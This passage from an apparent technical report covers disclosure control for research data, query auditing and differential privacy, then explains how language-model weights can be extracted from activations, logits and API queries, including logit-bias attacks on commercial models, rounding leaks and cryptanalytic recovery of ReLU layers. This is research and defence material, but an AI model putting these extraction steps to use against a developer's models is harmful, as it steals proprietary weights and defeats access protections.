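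If one team had submitted both results, its memo would have listed an implicit sample of one person, and the officer would have refused the second average. With two teams, the rule works only if the second knows about the first, because researchers have to report implicit samples involving other projects only when they know of them. The U.S. Census Bureau accepts that knowing every earlier release from the same data is "difficult if not impossible" and expects researchers at least to keep track of their own.

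The other protections would not help much. Two averages are far below a volume limit, and SACRO would pass both. A checker following Ritchie's guide would look at the first release only if the second seemed familiar. The second team might find the first team's paper, but the exact sample sizes would be in the first project's files, which the Census Bureau moves to backup tape two years after a project ends.

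The seven-year delay would protect the tuner only if the data had changed. Both teams used the same year's records, so the delay does not affect the calculation. If the second team had used a later year's records, everyone's income would have changed between the two averages, and subtraction would have given a guess at best.

Examining the first release more carefully could not have prevented this, because the checker had nothing to compare it with and couldn't know what a stranger would request seven years later. Checkers also can't know what readers already know, such as how many of a state's piano tuners are over 80.

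Training and legal agreements are meant to cover some of this gap. Researchers at the US centres take a lifelong oath of confidentiality, and if they disclose confidential information they can be fined up to $250,000, imprisoned for five years, or both. Some European institutions rely on researchers even more. Green and colleagues report that Sweden made researchers responsible for preventing disclosure from combined results, while the European Central Bank did not check its researchers' output and asked them to accept permanent responsibility for any harm. Of the 11 centres that answered the question in the 2016 survey, eight trained researchers to check their own output, but only one required refresher training.

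Training can prevent some accidental overlaps, for example by persuading researchers to finalise their samples before releasing any numbers. But neither team in the example broke a rule, and the reader who does the subtraction never signed an agreement. The tuner's privacy depends mostly on no such reader comparing the two papers.

Agreements matter more if a researcher creates the overlap on purpose. Ritchie says that output checking does not account for researchers who deliberately falsify results to leak data, because a checker probably couldn't detect the falsification. He leaves that risk to the process that decides who gets access.

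## Automatic query refusal and privacy budgets

A computer that answers every query itself can keep a complete record of its answers and compare each new result with 10,000 earlier ones, which no human checker can do. It can refuse any query whose answer would complete an attack, a method called query auditing. Or it can add noise to every answer and stop answering when the total privacy loss reaches a fixed limit, called a privacy budget.

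### An audit for sums

Francis Chin and Gultekin Ozsoyoglu published a method for auditing sum queries in 1982. A program called the auditor stores each answered query as a row of a matrix with one column per person. The row has a 1 for everyone in the sum and a 0 for everyone else. When a new query arrives, the auditor checks whether adding and subtracting multiples of the rows, including the new one, could produce a row with a single non-zero entry. If so, it refuses the query, because that row would reveal one person's value.

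Suppose four employees earn a = 30, b = 45, c = 25 and d = 60, in thousands of pounds, and an analyst asks for six totals in this order:

| Query | Response |
|---|---|
| a + b + c + d | 160 |
| a + b | 75 |
| a + c | 55 |
| b + c | refused |
| b + d | 105 |
| a + d | refused |

After the first three answers, the auditor can simplify its matrix by Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving simultaneous equations:

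| a | b | c | d | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 105 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 85 |

If any combination of answers isolated a person, one row of the simplified matrix would have a single non-zero entry. No row does, so the first three answers are safe by this test. But answering the query b + c would reveal d, because subtracting the second and third rows from b + c leaves −2d. The other rows would then reveal everyone else. The query b + d is harmless because the analyst can already calculate it from the first and third answers.

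From this point on, the auditor will answer queries about only five of the 15 possible groups: the whole staff, a + b, c + d, a + c and b + d. In general, it can give at most n − 1 independent answers about n people. Checking a query about 1,000 people takes little computation, on the order of a million arithmetic steps. The auditor also checks each query against all the earlier answers together, so it would have refused the fifth total in the brewery example.

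However, the test prevents only a narrow kind of disclosure. The first row of the simplified matrix shows that D earns 30 more than A, so employee A can work out D's salary, and then everybody's. The test also permits combinations that isolate two people. To enforce a cell threshold of ten, the auditor would have to rule out every combination that covers nine people or fewer, and 1,000 people can form more than 10²¹ groups of nine.

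### Other kinds of query

Chin and Ozsoyoglu's audit assumes that a value could be any number. If the four secrets are yes/no answers coded as 1 and 0 and sum to 4, a single query reveals all of them, although the matrix has only one row. Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved in 2000 that auditing sums of yes/no values is coNP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They also found an efficient method for queries that cover a range of one ordered variable, such as everyone aged 30 to 45.

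An auditor can also check queries efficiently if analysts ask only for maximums. Chin showed in 1986 that auditing becomes NP-hard when analysts can ask for both sums and maximums.

### What a refusal reveals

An auditor that uses the true answer to decide whether to refuse a query can disclose a secret by refusing. Suppose it has reported that the maximum of a, b and c is 5, and the analyst now asks for the maximum of a and b. If that is also 5, c could be any value up to 5, so the auditor answers. If it is less than 5, answering would reveal that c is 5, so the auditor refuses. An analyst who knows how the auditor works can conclude from the refusal that c is 5.

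Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim describe an even worse case in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). An auditor discloses that three values sum to 15, then refuses to give their maximum. The maximum can't be below 5, because the sum would then be less than 15. If it were above 5, several sets of values would fit and the auditor would have answered. So the maximum is 5, and the refusal reveals that all three values are 5.

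Kenthapadi and colleagues' remedy is a "simulatable" auditor, which decides whether to refuse a query without looking at the data. It uses only the earlier queries, their answers and the new query, and refuses if any possible answer would expose someone. Analysts could run the same program themselves and predict every refusal, so they learn nothing about the data from a refusal. The audit for sums is already simulatable because it depends only on who is in each group.

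For maximums, this protection blocks many useful answers. Once the auditor has reported that the maximum of a, b and c is 5, it must always refuse the maximum of a and b, because an answer of 4 would reveal that c is 5. If the three values are different and in random order, c is the largest only a third of the time, so two-thirds of these refusals are unnecessary. When the first query covers 100 people and the second leaves one out, 99% are unnecessary.

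After n − 1 independent answers to sum queries, the auditor must refuse every query that isn't a combination of earlier ones, for as long as the data exist. The first analysts therefore determine what later ones can learn, and someone could use up the answers on trivial questions. Keeping a separate record for each analyst would not help, because two analysts could combine their answers.

Kenthapadi and colleagues also wanted to stop analysts from learning a value approximately. Their stricter auditor refuses a query if the answer could greatly change the probability that someone's value lies in a particular range. Calculating those probabilities requires assuming a distribution for the data.

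### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the results, so it needs no assumptions about the data or what an attacker knows. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, three years after Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction theorem.

The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) gives the definition in terms of two databases, x and x′, that differ by one record. Let M be a program that adds random noise to its results, and let E be any set of possible results. For a privacy loss of ε (epsilon), M must satisfy:

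P(M(x) is in E) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(x′) is in E)

The same must hold with x and x′ swapped. exp(ε) means 2.718… raised to the power ε. When ε is 0, the results are equally likely with or without the person's record, so they convey no information about the data. When ε is 0.1, no result can be more than about 10.5% more likely in one case than the other.

The Laplace mechanism is the simplest way to meet this definition. It adds a random number to the answer, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the distribution is the sensitivity divided by ε, where the sensitivity is the most that one person's record can change the answer. For a count, the sensitivity is 1. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times the scale.

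In the medical practice described earlier, 38 patients were receiving treatment for depression, or 37 without the newest patient. With ε at 0.1, noise of size z has a probability density proportional to exp(−0.1 × |z|). If the practice publishes 45, that result is 7 away from 38 and 8 away from 37, so it is exp(0.1), or 1.105, times as likely if the new patient is receiving treatment as if they are not. No result could give a higher ratio, because 37 and 38 are only 1 apart. A neighbour who thought there was a 50% chance that the patient was receiving treatment could become at most 52.5% sure. The table that leaves out the new patient adds nothing to the patient's privacy loss.

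The noise here, with a standard deviation of about 14, makes a count of 38 nearly useless but would hardly matter in a count of 38,000.

### The total loss from 100 queries

Each further answer adds to the privacy loss. Under basic composition, the total is at most the sum of the individual losses, so 100 queries with an ε of 0.1 have a total ε of at most 10. At that limit, the neighbour's certainty could rise from 50% to as much as 99.995%. Each answer has the same Laplace noise as before, but the neighbour can now use 100 answers to infer one record.

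The sum is a worst case, in which every answer points the attacker towards the truth as strongly as possible. In practice, some answers point the wrong way and partly cancel the others. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove a result called advanced composition. It gives a lower total in exchange for a small allowance, δ (delta), which is added to the right-hand side of the definition and works roughly as a probability that the limit fails. For k queries:

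total ε = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(exp(ε) − 1)

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.05, so the total is about 6.3. Both limits are valid, so a service can use the lower one.

| Queries | ε per query | Basic total | Advanced total, δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 224 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 6.3 |

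A privacy budget sets the total ε first, and the noise for each query is calculated from it. If a service wants to answer 100 counting queries with a total ε of 1, basic composition allows each query an ε of 0.01, and the noise has a standard deviation of 141. Advanced composition reduces the standard deviation to about 77. When the budget runs out, the service has to stop answering.

Under advanced composition, the noise needed in each answer for a fixed total privacy budget grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries. A service that answers n counting queries on n records therefore needs errors of around √n, the level at which Dinur and Nissim's attack stops working.

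The 2020 census used a total far above such small ones. According to the National Academies, the Census Bureau allowed an ε of 17.14 for the redistricting file's tables about people and 2.47 for those about housing. At the combined ε of 19.61, exp(ε) is about 330 million, so the formal guarantee rules out very little. Actual protection can be much stronger than the guarantee, but the National Academies consider it hard to know how much the file has. The best evidence is Abowd and colleagues' test on 2010 data, in which the 2020 system reduced correct links for the most vulnerable people to about the rate of guessing.

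### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, however powerful their computer is, and whatever they do with the answers. It would therefore have protected the piano tuner whose income appeared in only one of two published averages. Suppose both teams had capped incomes at $200,000 and added Laplace noise with an ε of 1 to a total for about 300 people. Each average would typically have been off by about $900. A reader trying to recover the tuner's income would have multiplied each average by about 300 and subtracted, leaving an error with a standard deviation of about $400,000.

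The two teams would not have needed to know about each other. The data's owner would only have had to add the two privacy losses, without comparing samples or looking up the first paper.

Analysts who collude can't get around the guarantee either. If ten analysts share a budget of 10 and each makes ten queries with an ε of 0.1, their 100 combined answers have a total ε of 10, which is within the budget. This works only if a single budget covers all queries on the data. If each analyst had a separate budget of 10, the group's total ε could reach 100.

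Differential privacy does not stop people from learning facts about a population and applying them to an individual. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may conclude that a particular smoker is at higher risk, whether or not the smoker took part. The protection also weakens for groups. For a family of five taken as a whole, the privacy loss is up to five times ε. The guarantee covers only the noisy program's output, so it does not protect against an employee who copies the records.

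Exact figures released alongside the noisy ones need separate protection. The Census Bureau published some 2020 totals without noise, including state populations, and the National Academies point out that this increases the risk of disclosure. The Bureau also raised negative counts to at least zero and adjusted others to fit the exact totals, which tended to make small populations look too large. The National Academies judge that these adjustments made the process "translucent at best".

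### The US order against added noise

The US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or DAO 216-26, took effect on June 4, 2026, and bans "noise infusion" at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It defines noise infusion as adding random values to entries in a dataset. It makes coarsening, such as rounding, grouping or giving ranges, the preferred protection. The agencies can withhold figures only as a last resort, and they must still obey confidentiality law.

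The order names accurate and objective information as the department's primary objective, but Quinterno's *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (2026) notes that the order gives no reason for the change. A department spokesperson told Wang that "indiscriminate use" of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not respond to a request for examples. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) also cites concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

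Census Bureau leaders gave a fuller explanation at a statistical conference on August 2. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that the leaders argued that noise is hard to explain to users and that the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality is a policy choice. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* the further argument that users can see coarsening and suppression, and so can allow for their effects.

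The National Academies' criticism of the 2020 adjustments gives some support to the complaint about explaining noise. But users can allow for ordinary Laplace noise too, since an agency can publish its exact distribution. Coarsening also makes figures less accurate. Jarosz and colleagues report that the Bureau's interpretation of the order still permits some randomness, including random subsampling and probabilistic rounding. Probabilistic rounding might turn a count of 12 into 10 with 60% probability or 15 with 40% probability. Hart adds that this method needs approval for each product and is not available for the 2030 census.

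Dwork and her co-signatories argue that the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. They write that coarsening and suppression worked for most national figures but failed for detailed local and business data, so agencies turned to noise. Desfontaines adds in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau chose differential privacy for the 2020 census because it kept the data more useful than the other methods that stopped reconstruction. He predicts that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or very unsafe. His prediction is plausible for census blocks but goes too far for the main economic indicators, most of which already rely on suppression.

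Critics also object to how the department made the decision. Jarosz and colleagues report complaints that the department bypassed the public and expert review usual for such a large change in method. Dwork and her co-signatories attribute the order to politics. They cite a complaint from an organisation founded by Russell Vought, the White House budget director, that differential privacy made it impossible to establish individuals' citizenship status from the census. Jarosz and colleagues point to leaked plans for 2030 that give the order as a reason for dropping questions on race and ethnicity. Bureau officials denied any political objective, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

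George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, told the conference that the Bureau's reading of confidentiality law had not changed, and that the law forbids publishing data that permit reconstruction. If the Bureau keeps to that reading, it will probably have to publish less detail. It will also need another way to measure the combined risk of its tables, because exact figures have no ε to add up. According to Hart, officials have not yet said what will replace formal privacy accounting. The Bureau could audit the tables, but counts of people are whole numbers, which can make auditing very hard. Abowd and colleagues' software tested every block for 2010, but only against a fixed set of tables.

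### Delayed and missing data

The Bureau accepts that coarsening and suppression can reduce the amount and detail of its data, especially for small areas and groups. Accounts of the August conference differ on how much will be removed. Hart heard leaders say that no statistical product would end because of the order. Talking Points Memo, relying on attendees' notes, reports that officials confirmed entire datasets would be pulled from publication. A product could lose many of its tables and still continue under the same name, which may explain part of the difference.

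Jarosz and colleagues report that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980 and had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block figures for only some areas. In North Carolina, where Quinterno coordinates the state's data centre, 59% of incorporated municipalities have 2,500 or fewer residents.

Some products will change slowly. The Bureau's workforce statistics draw on state records, and agreements with 12 states require noise, so the Bureau will keep using it there until the agreements change. The American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, combines five years of responses for its most local figures, so its first five-year release entirely without noise will be the one for 2029.

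That survey has also had the clearest disruption so far. In August, the Bureau postponed the 2025 one-year figures, which it normally publishes in September, while it assessed the order. In a notice, the Census Bureau (2026) scheduled them for October 29, with minimum populations of 65,000 for the main tables and 20,000 for a simpler set. It released them that day as *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026). The five-year figures usually appear in December, but on December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was working towards releasing them in January 2027. It plans to publish a trial version of its 2030 census protections in mid-2027. Wang notes that a new president could revoke the order before that census.

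The order does not generally apply to results from the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. The Bureau explained in August that outside researchers who produce reports there may use other methods, including noise, if they add a disclaimer that the views are their own. Hart reports that the Bureau is still reviewing joint projects that directly involve its staff. Jarosz and colleagues expect more researchers to turn to the centres as public files lose detail, which would give disclosure officers more overlapping samples to track.

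## Solving for a linear layer from activations and logits

Huth and colleagues recovered 250 hidden BMI values from DataSHIELD because each query gave them a sum of those values multiplied by numbers they already knew. In a linear layer y = Wx, each entry of the output y is likewise a sum of weights from W multiplied by entries of the input x. An analyst who has enough inputs and outputs can solve for the weights.

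Suppose W has the rows (2, −1) and (0.5, 3). An analyst who doesn't know them obtains two inputs and their outputs:

| Input | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 | 6.5 |
| (3, 1) | 5 | 4.5 |

For the first row, the first input gives the equation w₁₁ + 2w₁₂ = 0. The true weights satisfy it, but so do other pairs, such as 4 and −2 or 0 and 0. The second input adds 3w₁₁ + w₁₂ = 5, and only 2 and −1 satisfy both equations. The second column of outputs gives the second row's weights, 0.5 and 3, in the same way. If the second input had been (2, 4), its outputs would have been double the first ones, and the analyst would have learned nothing more.

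With d inputs to the matrix, each row has d unknown weights, and every new input gives one equation per row. So d linearly independent inputs determine the whole matrix. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix X and the outputs are the columns of Y, then Y = WX. When there are more than d inputs, the analyst can use the least-squares formula:

W = YX'(XX')⁻¹

Solving for a linear layer is ordinary regression, with activations as the records and the secret weights as the coefficients. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes attacks that recover linear models, such as logistic regressions, by solving similar equations.

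### Counting the inputs

A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16,777,216 weights. Each token gives 4,096 equations, so 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 English words, could be enough to solve for them. A matrix with three times as many outputs would need no more text, because each token would give three times as many equations.

The inputs and outputs for those tokens come to 33.6 million numbers, or about 67 megabytes at 16 bits each, which is a small request for interpretability research. This count comes from arithmetic alone and assumes that the numbers are precise and the 4,096 inputs are linearly independent.

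### What has to leave the environment

Solving for a matrix requires released files that contain both its input and output vectors for the same tokens. The usual way of saving activations doesn't provide this for most of a model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, for two families of language models, Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library returns vectors nearly all of which come from the boundaries between blocks. A block contains several matrices and nonlinear steps, so no single matrix connects one saved vector to the next. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) notes that numerical outputs do not reduce the exact recovery of a deep network to ordinary linear regression.

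Unlike the other vectors, the last one is saved after the library applies the model's final normalisation, so it is the direct input to the matrix that produces the logits. A researcher who leaves with the standard activations and the full logits for the same tokens therefore has both the inputs and outputs of that matrix, perhaps without realising it. Least squares would give the weights as the developer stored them, apart from rounding error.

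Researchers can also expose matrices inside a block. In the usual design, someone with the vectors entering a block and the queries computed from them could recover the query matrix. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' service for open-weight models lets researchers save internal values like these.

### What gets in the way

Even a large number of inputs may produce activations that span too few directions. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) examined 10,000 final activations from GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose activations each contain 768 numbers. At the model's default precision, the activations spanned only 757 directions. At higher precision they spanned all 768, but about a dozen of those directions were much weaker than the rest.

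An analyst can't learn what a matrix does to directions that never occur in its inputs. In a toy network from Khilar's *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), the inputs to one matrix covered 8 of 64 directions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers needed to specify that matrix had no effect on any output. An analyst could fill them in arbitrarily and still have a copy that worked on the same kind of input.

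Rounding matters most when inputs are nearly parallel. In the two-by-two example, rounding the outputs to one decimal place could change the estimate of w₁₁ by at most 0.03. But if the inputs were (1, 2) and (1.01, 2), the first row's outputs would be 0 and 0.02. Both would round to 0, and the analyst would conclude that w₁₁ is 0 instead of 2. Extra tokens help if their inputs point in new directions, and they also average out some of the rounding error.

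An analyst can work around normalisation. The common version divides each vector by its root-mean-square size, then multiplies each entry by a learned number. If the released vector comes from before this step, regressing the outputs on it directly will fail, because the divisor changes from token to token. But the analyst can do the division first, since it needs only the vector and a tiny constant. The regression then returns the weights with the learned multipliers included, which produce the same outputs.

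Averaging protects weights less than it protects patients. The average output of a matrix W is exactly W times the average input, so averages over the same tokens still give valid equations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* used the average of the last eight tokens in each prompt. With such averages, an analyst would need 4,096 prompts instead of 4,096 tokens. A cell threshold of ten tokens would have the same limited effect. Averaging protects the weights more if normalisation falls between the two released vectors, because the analyst can't normalise each token from the average alone.

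### Finding the final matrix without its inputs

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn a great deal about the final matrix from the logits alone. Their attack works because a language model's vocabulary is much larger than its width. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

A model with a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens might have a final matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (3, 1) then produces the logits 3, 1 and 4, and the activation (2, 5) produces 2, 5 and 7. The third logit is always the sum of the other two, so all possible logit vectors lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. Its two dimensions reveal the model's width.

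For a real model, the attacker collects logits from many random prompts and puts them in a matrix. Singular value decomposition separates this matrix into independent patterns and gives the size of each, called its singular value. The number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank, which normally equals the model's width. Rounding errors make the remaining values tiny instead of zero, so the attacker counts the large values before the sharpest drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of large singular values rose with each prompt until it reached 2,048 and then stayed there.

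The attacker can also recover the final matrix from the patterns, but only up to a change of basis. In the small example, the rows (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 2) with the activation (2, 1) would also produce the logits 3, 1 and 4. The earlier layers could have produced either activation, so the attacker can't tell from the logits which matrix the developer stored. In general, the attacker obtains WG, where W is the stored matrix and G is an unknown invertible matrix. Carlini and colleagues prove that, for the usual transformer designs, it is impossible to recover W exactly from logits.

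At LLaMA's smallest width, G has 16.8 million entries and W has 131 million, so the logits determine about 87% of the numbers needed to specify W. They also reveal the final activations in the same unknown coordinates. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that log-probabilities for about as many tokens as the model is wide determine the final activation up to a linear transformation. An analyst who also has the stored activations for enough of the prompts can solve for G and remove the ambiguity.

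Carlini and colleagues first tested the attack on six open models. The estimated width was within one of the true value for five of them and was 757 for GPT-2 Small. After they chose the best G, the root-mean-square error in the weights was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

### Rebuilding logits from restricted outputs

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned full logits. Several returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens. They also let users add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens. OpenAI allowed biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens at a time.

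Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 12 and another token has a logit of 3. Adding a bias of 20 raises the second token's logit to 23 and puts it in the top five. Softmax subtracts the same amount from both logits, so the second token's log-probability is now 11 higher than the first's. Subtracting the bias of 20 from this difference shows that its original logit was 9 lower. Each query can compare four tokens with the most likely one, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only the model's width needs logits for slightly more tokens than that width.

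The attack is still possible if the service returns only the chosen token. The attacker raises the bias on a token until the model picks it. In the example, a bias of 8 is too small and a bias of 10 is enough, so the gap is between 8 and 10, and further queries narrow that range. The best version of this method adjusts many tokens at once and takes 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the method that uses log-probabilities.

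### Results on commercial models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five models that were on sale in January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the full matrix | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | – |
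| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | – |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had independently found the same weakness. They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, using queries that cost less than $1,000.

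OpenAI and Google changed their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI stopped logit biases from affecting the log-probabilities it reports. According to Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, major models no longer support the queries that the attack used.

Some services still release partial scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models show the top 20. Without a logit bias, the user can't choose which tokens appear. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) points out that each hidden logit could have any value up to the lowest visible one. For a model 4,096 wide, each new prompt adds 4,096 unknown activation values but at most 20 equations, so by that count the gap between unknowns and equations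 grows with every prompt.

A research environment that released full logits would therefore reveal much more than these services do. For a model as wide as the largest LLaMA, the logits for slightly more than 8,192 tokens would reveal both the width and the final matrix up to a change of basis. An attacker would not need a logit bias or thousands of queries per prompt.

### Output signatures

The final normalisation reveals more about the matrix. It puts activations on the surface of a sphere, which the final matrix stretches into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) show that this ellipse identifies the model. They compared outputs from four open models and found that each output was several orders of magnitude closer to its own model's ellipse than to any other. The test could also distinguish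 a finished model from its previous training checkpoint. Someone who knows the ellipse can identify the model from the log-probabilities for a single token position.

Fitting the ellipse also reduces the ambiguity in the matrix from any change of basis to a rotation, which roughly halves the number of unknowns. Carlini and colleagues had already done this for a model with 14 million weights. Finlayson and colleagues calculated what it would cost for larger ones, at OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

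| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

Computation time is an even bigger obstacle, because doubling the width multiplies it by about 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed their program on ellipses with up to 256 dimensions and extrapolated that a typical model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years on 64 processors. They treat that figure as a rough guide, and a better algorithm could reduce it.

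Researchers in a secure environment might not pay for each query, but the outputs for the largest model in the table would still take up about 550 gigabytes, even if each included only 8,192 logits stored at 16 bits apiece. An attacker who could get the stored final activations would need none of this.

### Recovering the common shift

Log-probabilities and chosen tokens reveal the differences between logits, but not a constant added to all of them. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) found that rounding can reveal this constant.

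In the 32-bit format they studied, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two, including 32. A model with logits of 30 and 28 gives the same probabilities as one with logits of 29.875 and 27.875, but adding 2 to the first logit and very slightly more than 4 to the second can produce different top tokens. In the first model, both totals round to 32, and the tie can go to the first token. In the second model, the totals stay below 32, where the gap is smaller, so the tiny extra amount is not rounded away and the second token has the higher total.

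Chen and Gong used this effect to extract the complete final matrix of TinyStories-260K, a very small language model, from chosen tokens alone. They again recovered the matrix up to a change of basis, with errors of about one millionth or less. Each prompt required about 14,300 token choices, and 72 prompts were enough to find the width of 64. Without the common shift, the error was 0.189. In their tests, subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias removed the leak. A research environment that exported raw logits would reveal the shift directly.

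### Adding noise to the logits

Storing a model's weights at lower precision does little to hide its width. Carlini and colleagues reduced LLaMA 7B from 16 bits per weight to 8 and then 4, and the attack found the same width with the same number of queries.

Boyle and colleagues tried adding noise to the logits of Mistral-7B, which has a width of 4,096. In their tests, averaging began to remove independent noise after about 40 repetitions of each prompt. They therefore generated the noise from the final activation and a secret key, so the same prompt always gets the same noise. These are some of their results from 10,000 prompts, with a test of general knowledge, MMLU, as the measure of quality:

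| Change to the logits | Width hidden | MMLU score | Probability moved between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 57.78% | 0% |
| Add 1 to a quarter of them | Yes | 54.61% | 18% |
| Add random noise to a quarter of them | Yes | 55.28% | 14% |
| Compress low logits, then add the same noise | Yes | 56.55% | 50% |

Boyle and colleagues prefer the last method, which withstood every attack they tried and largely preserved the order of the most likely tokens. This method suits a chatbot, but it would be a poor choice for researchers who want the probabilities themselves, because it moves half of the total probability to different tokens. Even the simpler noise could spoil an estimate of how often a model does something rare.

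Khilar found that noise hid the width less well in a toy model. The attack identified the width of 64 even when the noise was as large as the logits, although the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise. This is probably because the toy model's directions are similar in strength, whereas large models have some very weak ones that noise can easily hide.

### The final matrix as a share of the model

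The final matrix is usually a small part of a large model. Its number of weights is the vocabulary multiplied by the width:

| Model | Vocabulary | Width | Weights in the final matrix | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-260K | 512 | 64 | 33 thousand | 13% |
| LLaMA 7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 131 million | 1.9% |
| LLaMA 65B | 32,000 | 8,192 | 262 million | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 8,192 | 1.05 billion | 1.5% |

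Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to the nonlinear layers beneath it. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) did find a use for the stolen matrix. It used the matrix to calculate gradients for the final layer, up to a change of basis, which helped detect whether a text was in a model's training data. This method outperformed others with similarly limited access, but did worse than those with full access to the model.

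Logits can also help someone imitate a model without recovering its other weights. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty arranged logits by prompt and response and found that the resulting matrices have low approximate rank. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated, even nonsensical, prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), by the same researchers, gives an efficient algorithm that provably learns a functional copy of any model with this structure from logit queries.

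## Recovering nonlinear blocks by choosing the inputs

Least squares recovers a linear layer, but most of a transformer's weights are in nonlinear blocks. A feed-forward block, for example, multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and then multiplies by a second matrix. An analyst who sees only the block's inputs and outputs doesn't know the values between the two matrices.

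Here is a small block with two ReLU neurons:

output = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The input (2, 1) gives 3 × 3 + 3 = 12. The analyst can write this as an equation in the unknown weights, but it is hard to solve because the outgoing weights multiply the incoming ones and the form of the equation depends on which neurons are on. Additional ordinary inputs only give more equations with the same problems.

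An analyst who can choose the inputs can avoid much of this difficulty by subtracting the outputs for neighbouring inputs. This can isolate one neuron, just as subtracting one table from another can isolate one patient.

### Where a neuron switches on

A ReLU neuron outputs zero until its weighted sum becomes positive. A ReLU network's output is therefore made of flat pieces that meet in a crease wherever a neuron switches on. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used these creases to extract whole networks.

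In the example, the first neuron is exactly at its switching point for the input (1, 2), because 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. The second neuron is already on. By making tiny changes to x₁ and x₂, the attacker measures how fast the output changes on each side of the crease:

| | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron on | 7 | −2 |
| First neuron off | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 6 | −3 |

The second neuron adds 1 to every slope, so it cancels when the slopes are subtracted. The difference, (6, −3), is three times the first neuron's weights. The factor of three doesn't matter, because the attacker can compensate for it in the next layer.

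The sign matters, and an attacker who doesn't know on which side the neuron is on could equally get (−6, 3). To find out, the attacker changes the input in a direction that affects only this neuron. Adding 0.1 to x₁ and subtracting 0.1 from x₂ raises the output from 3 to 3.9. The opposite change leaves the output at 3, so the neuron is off on that side.

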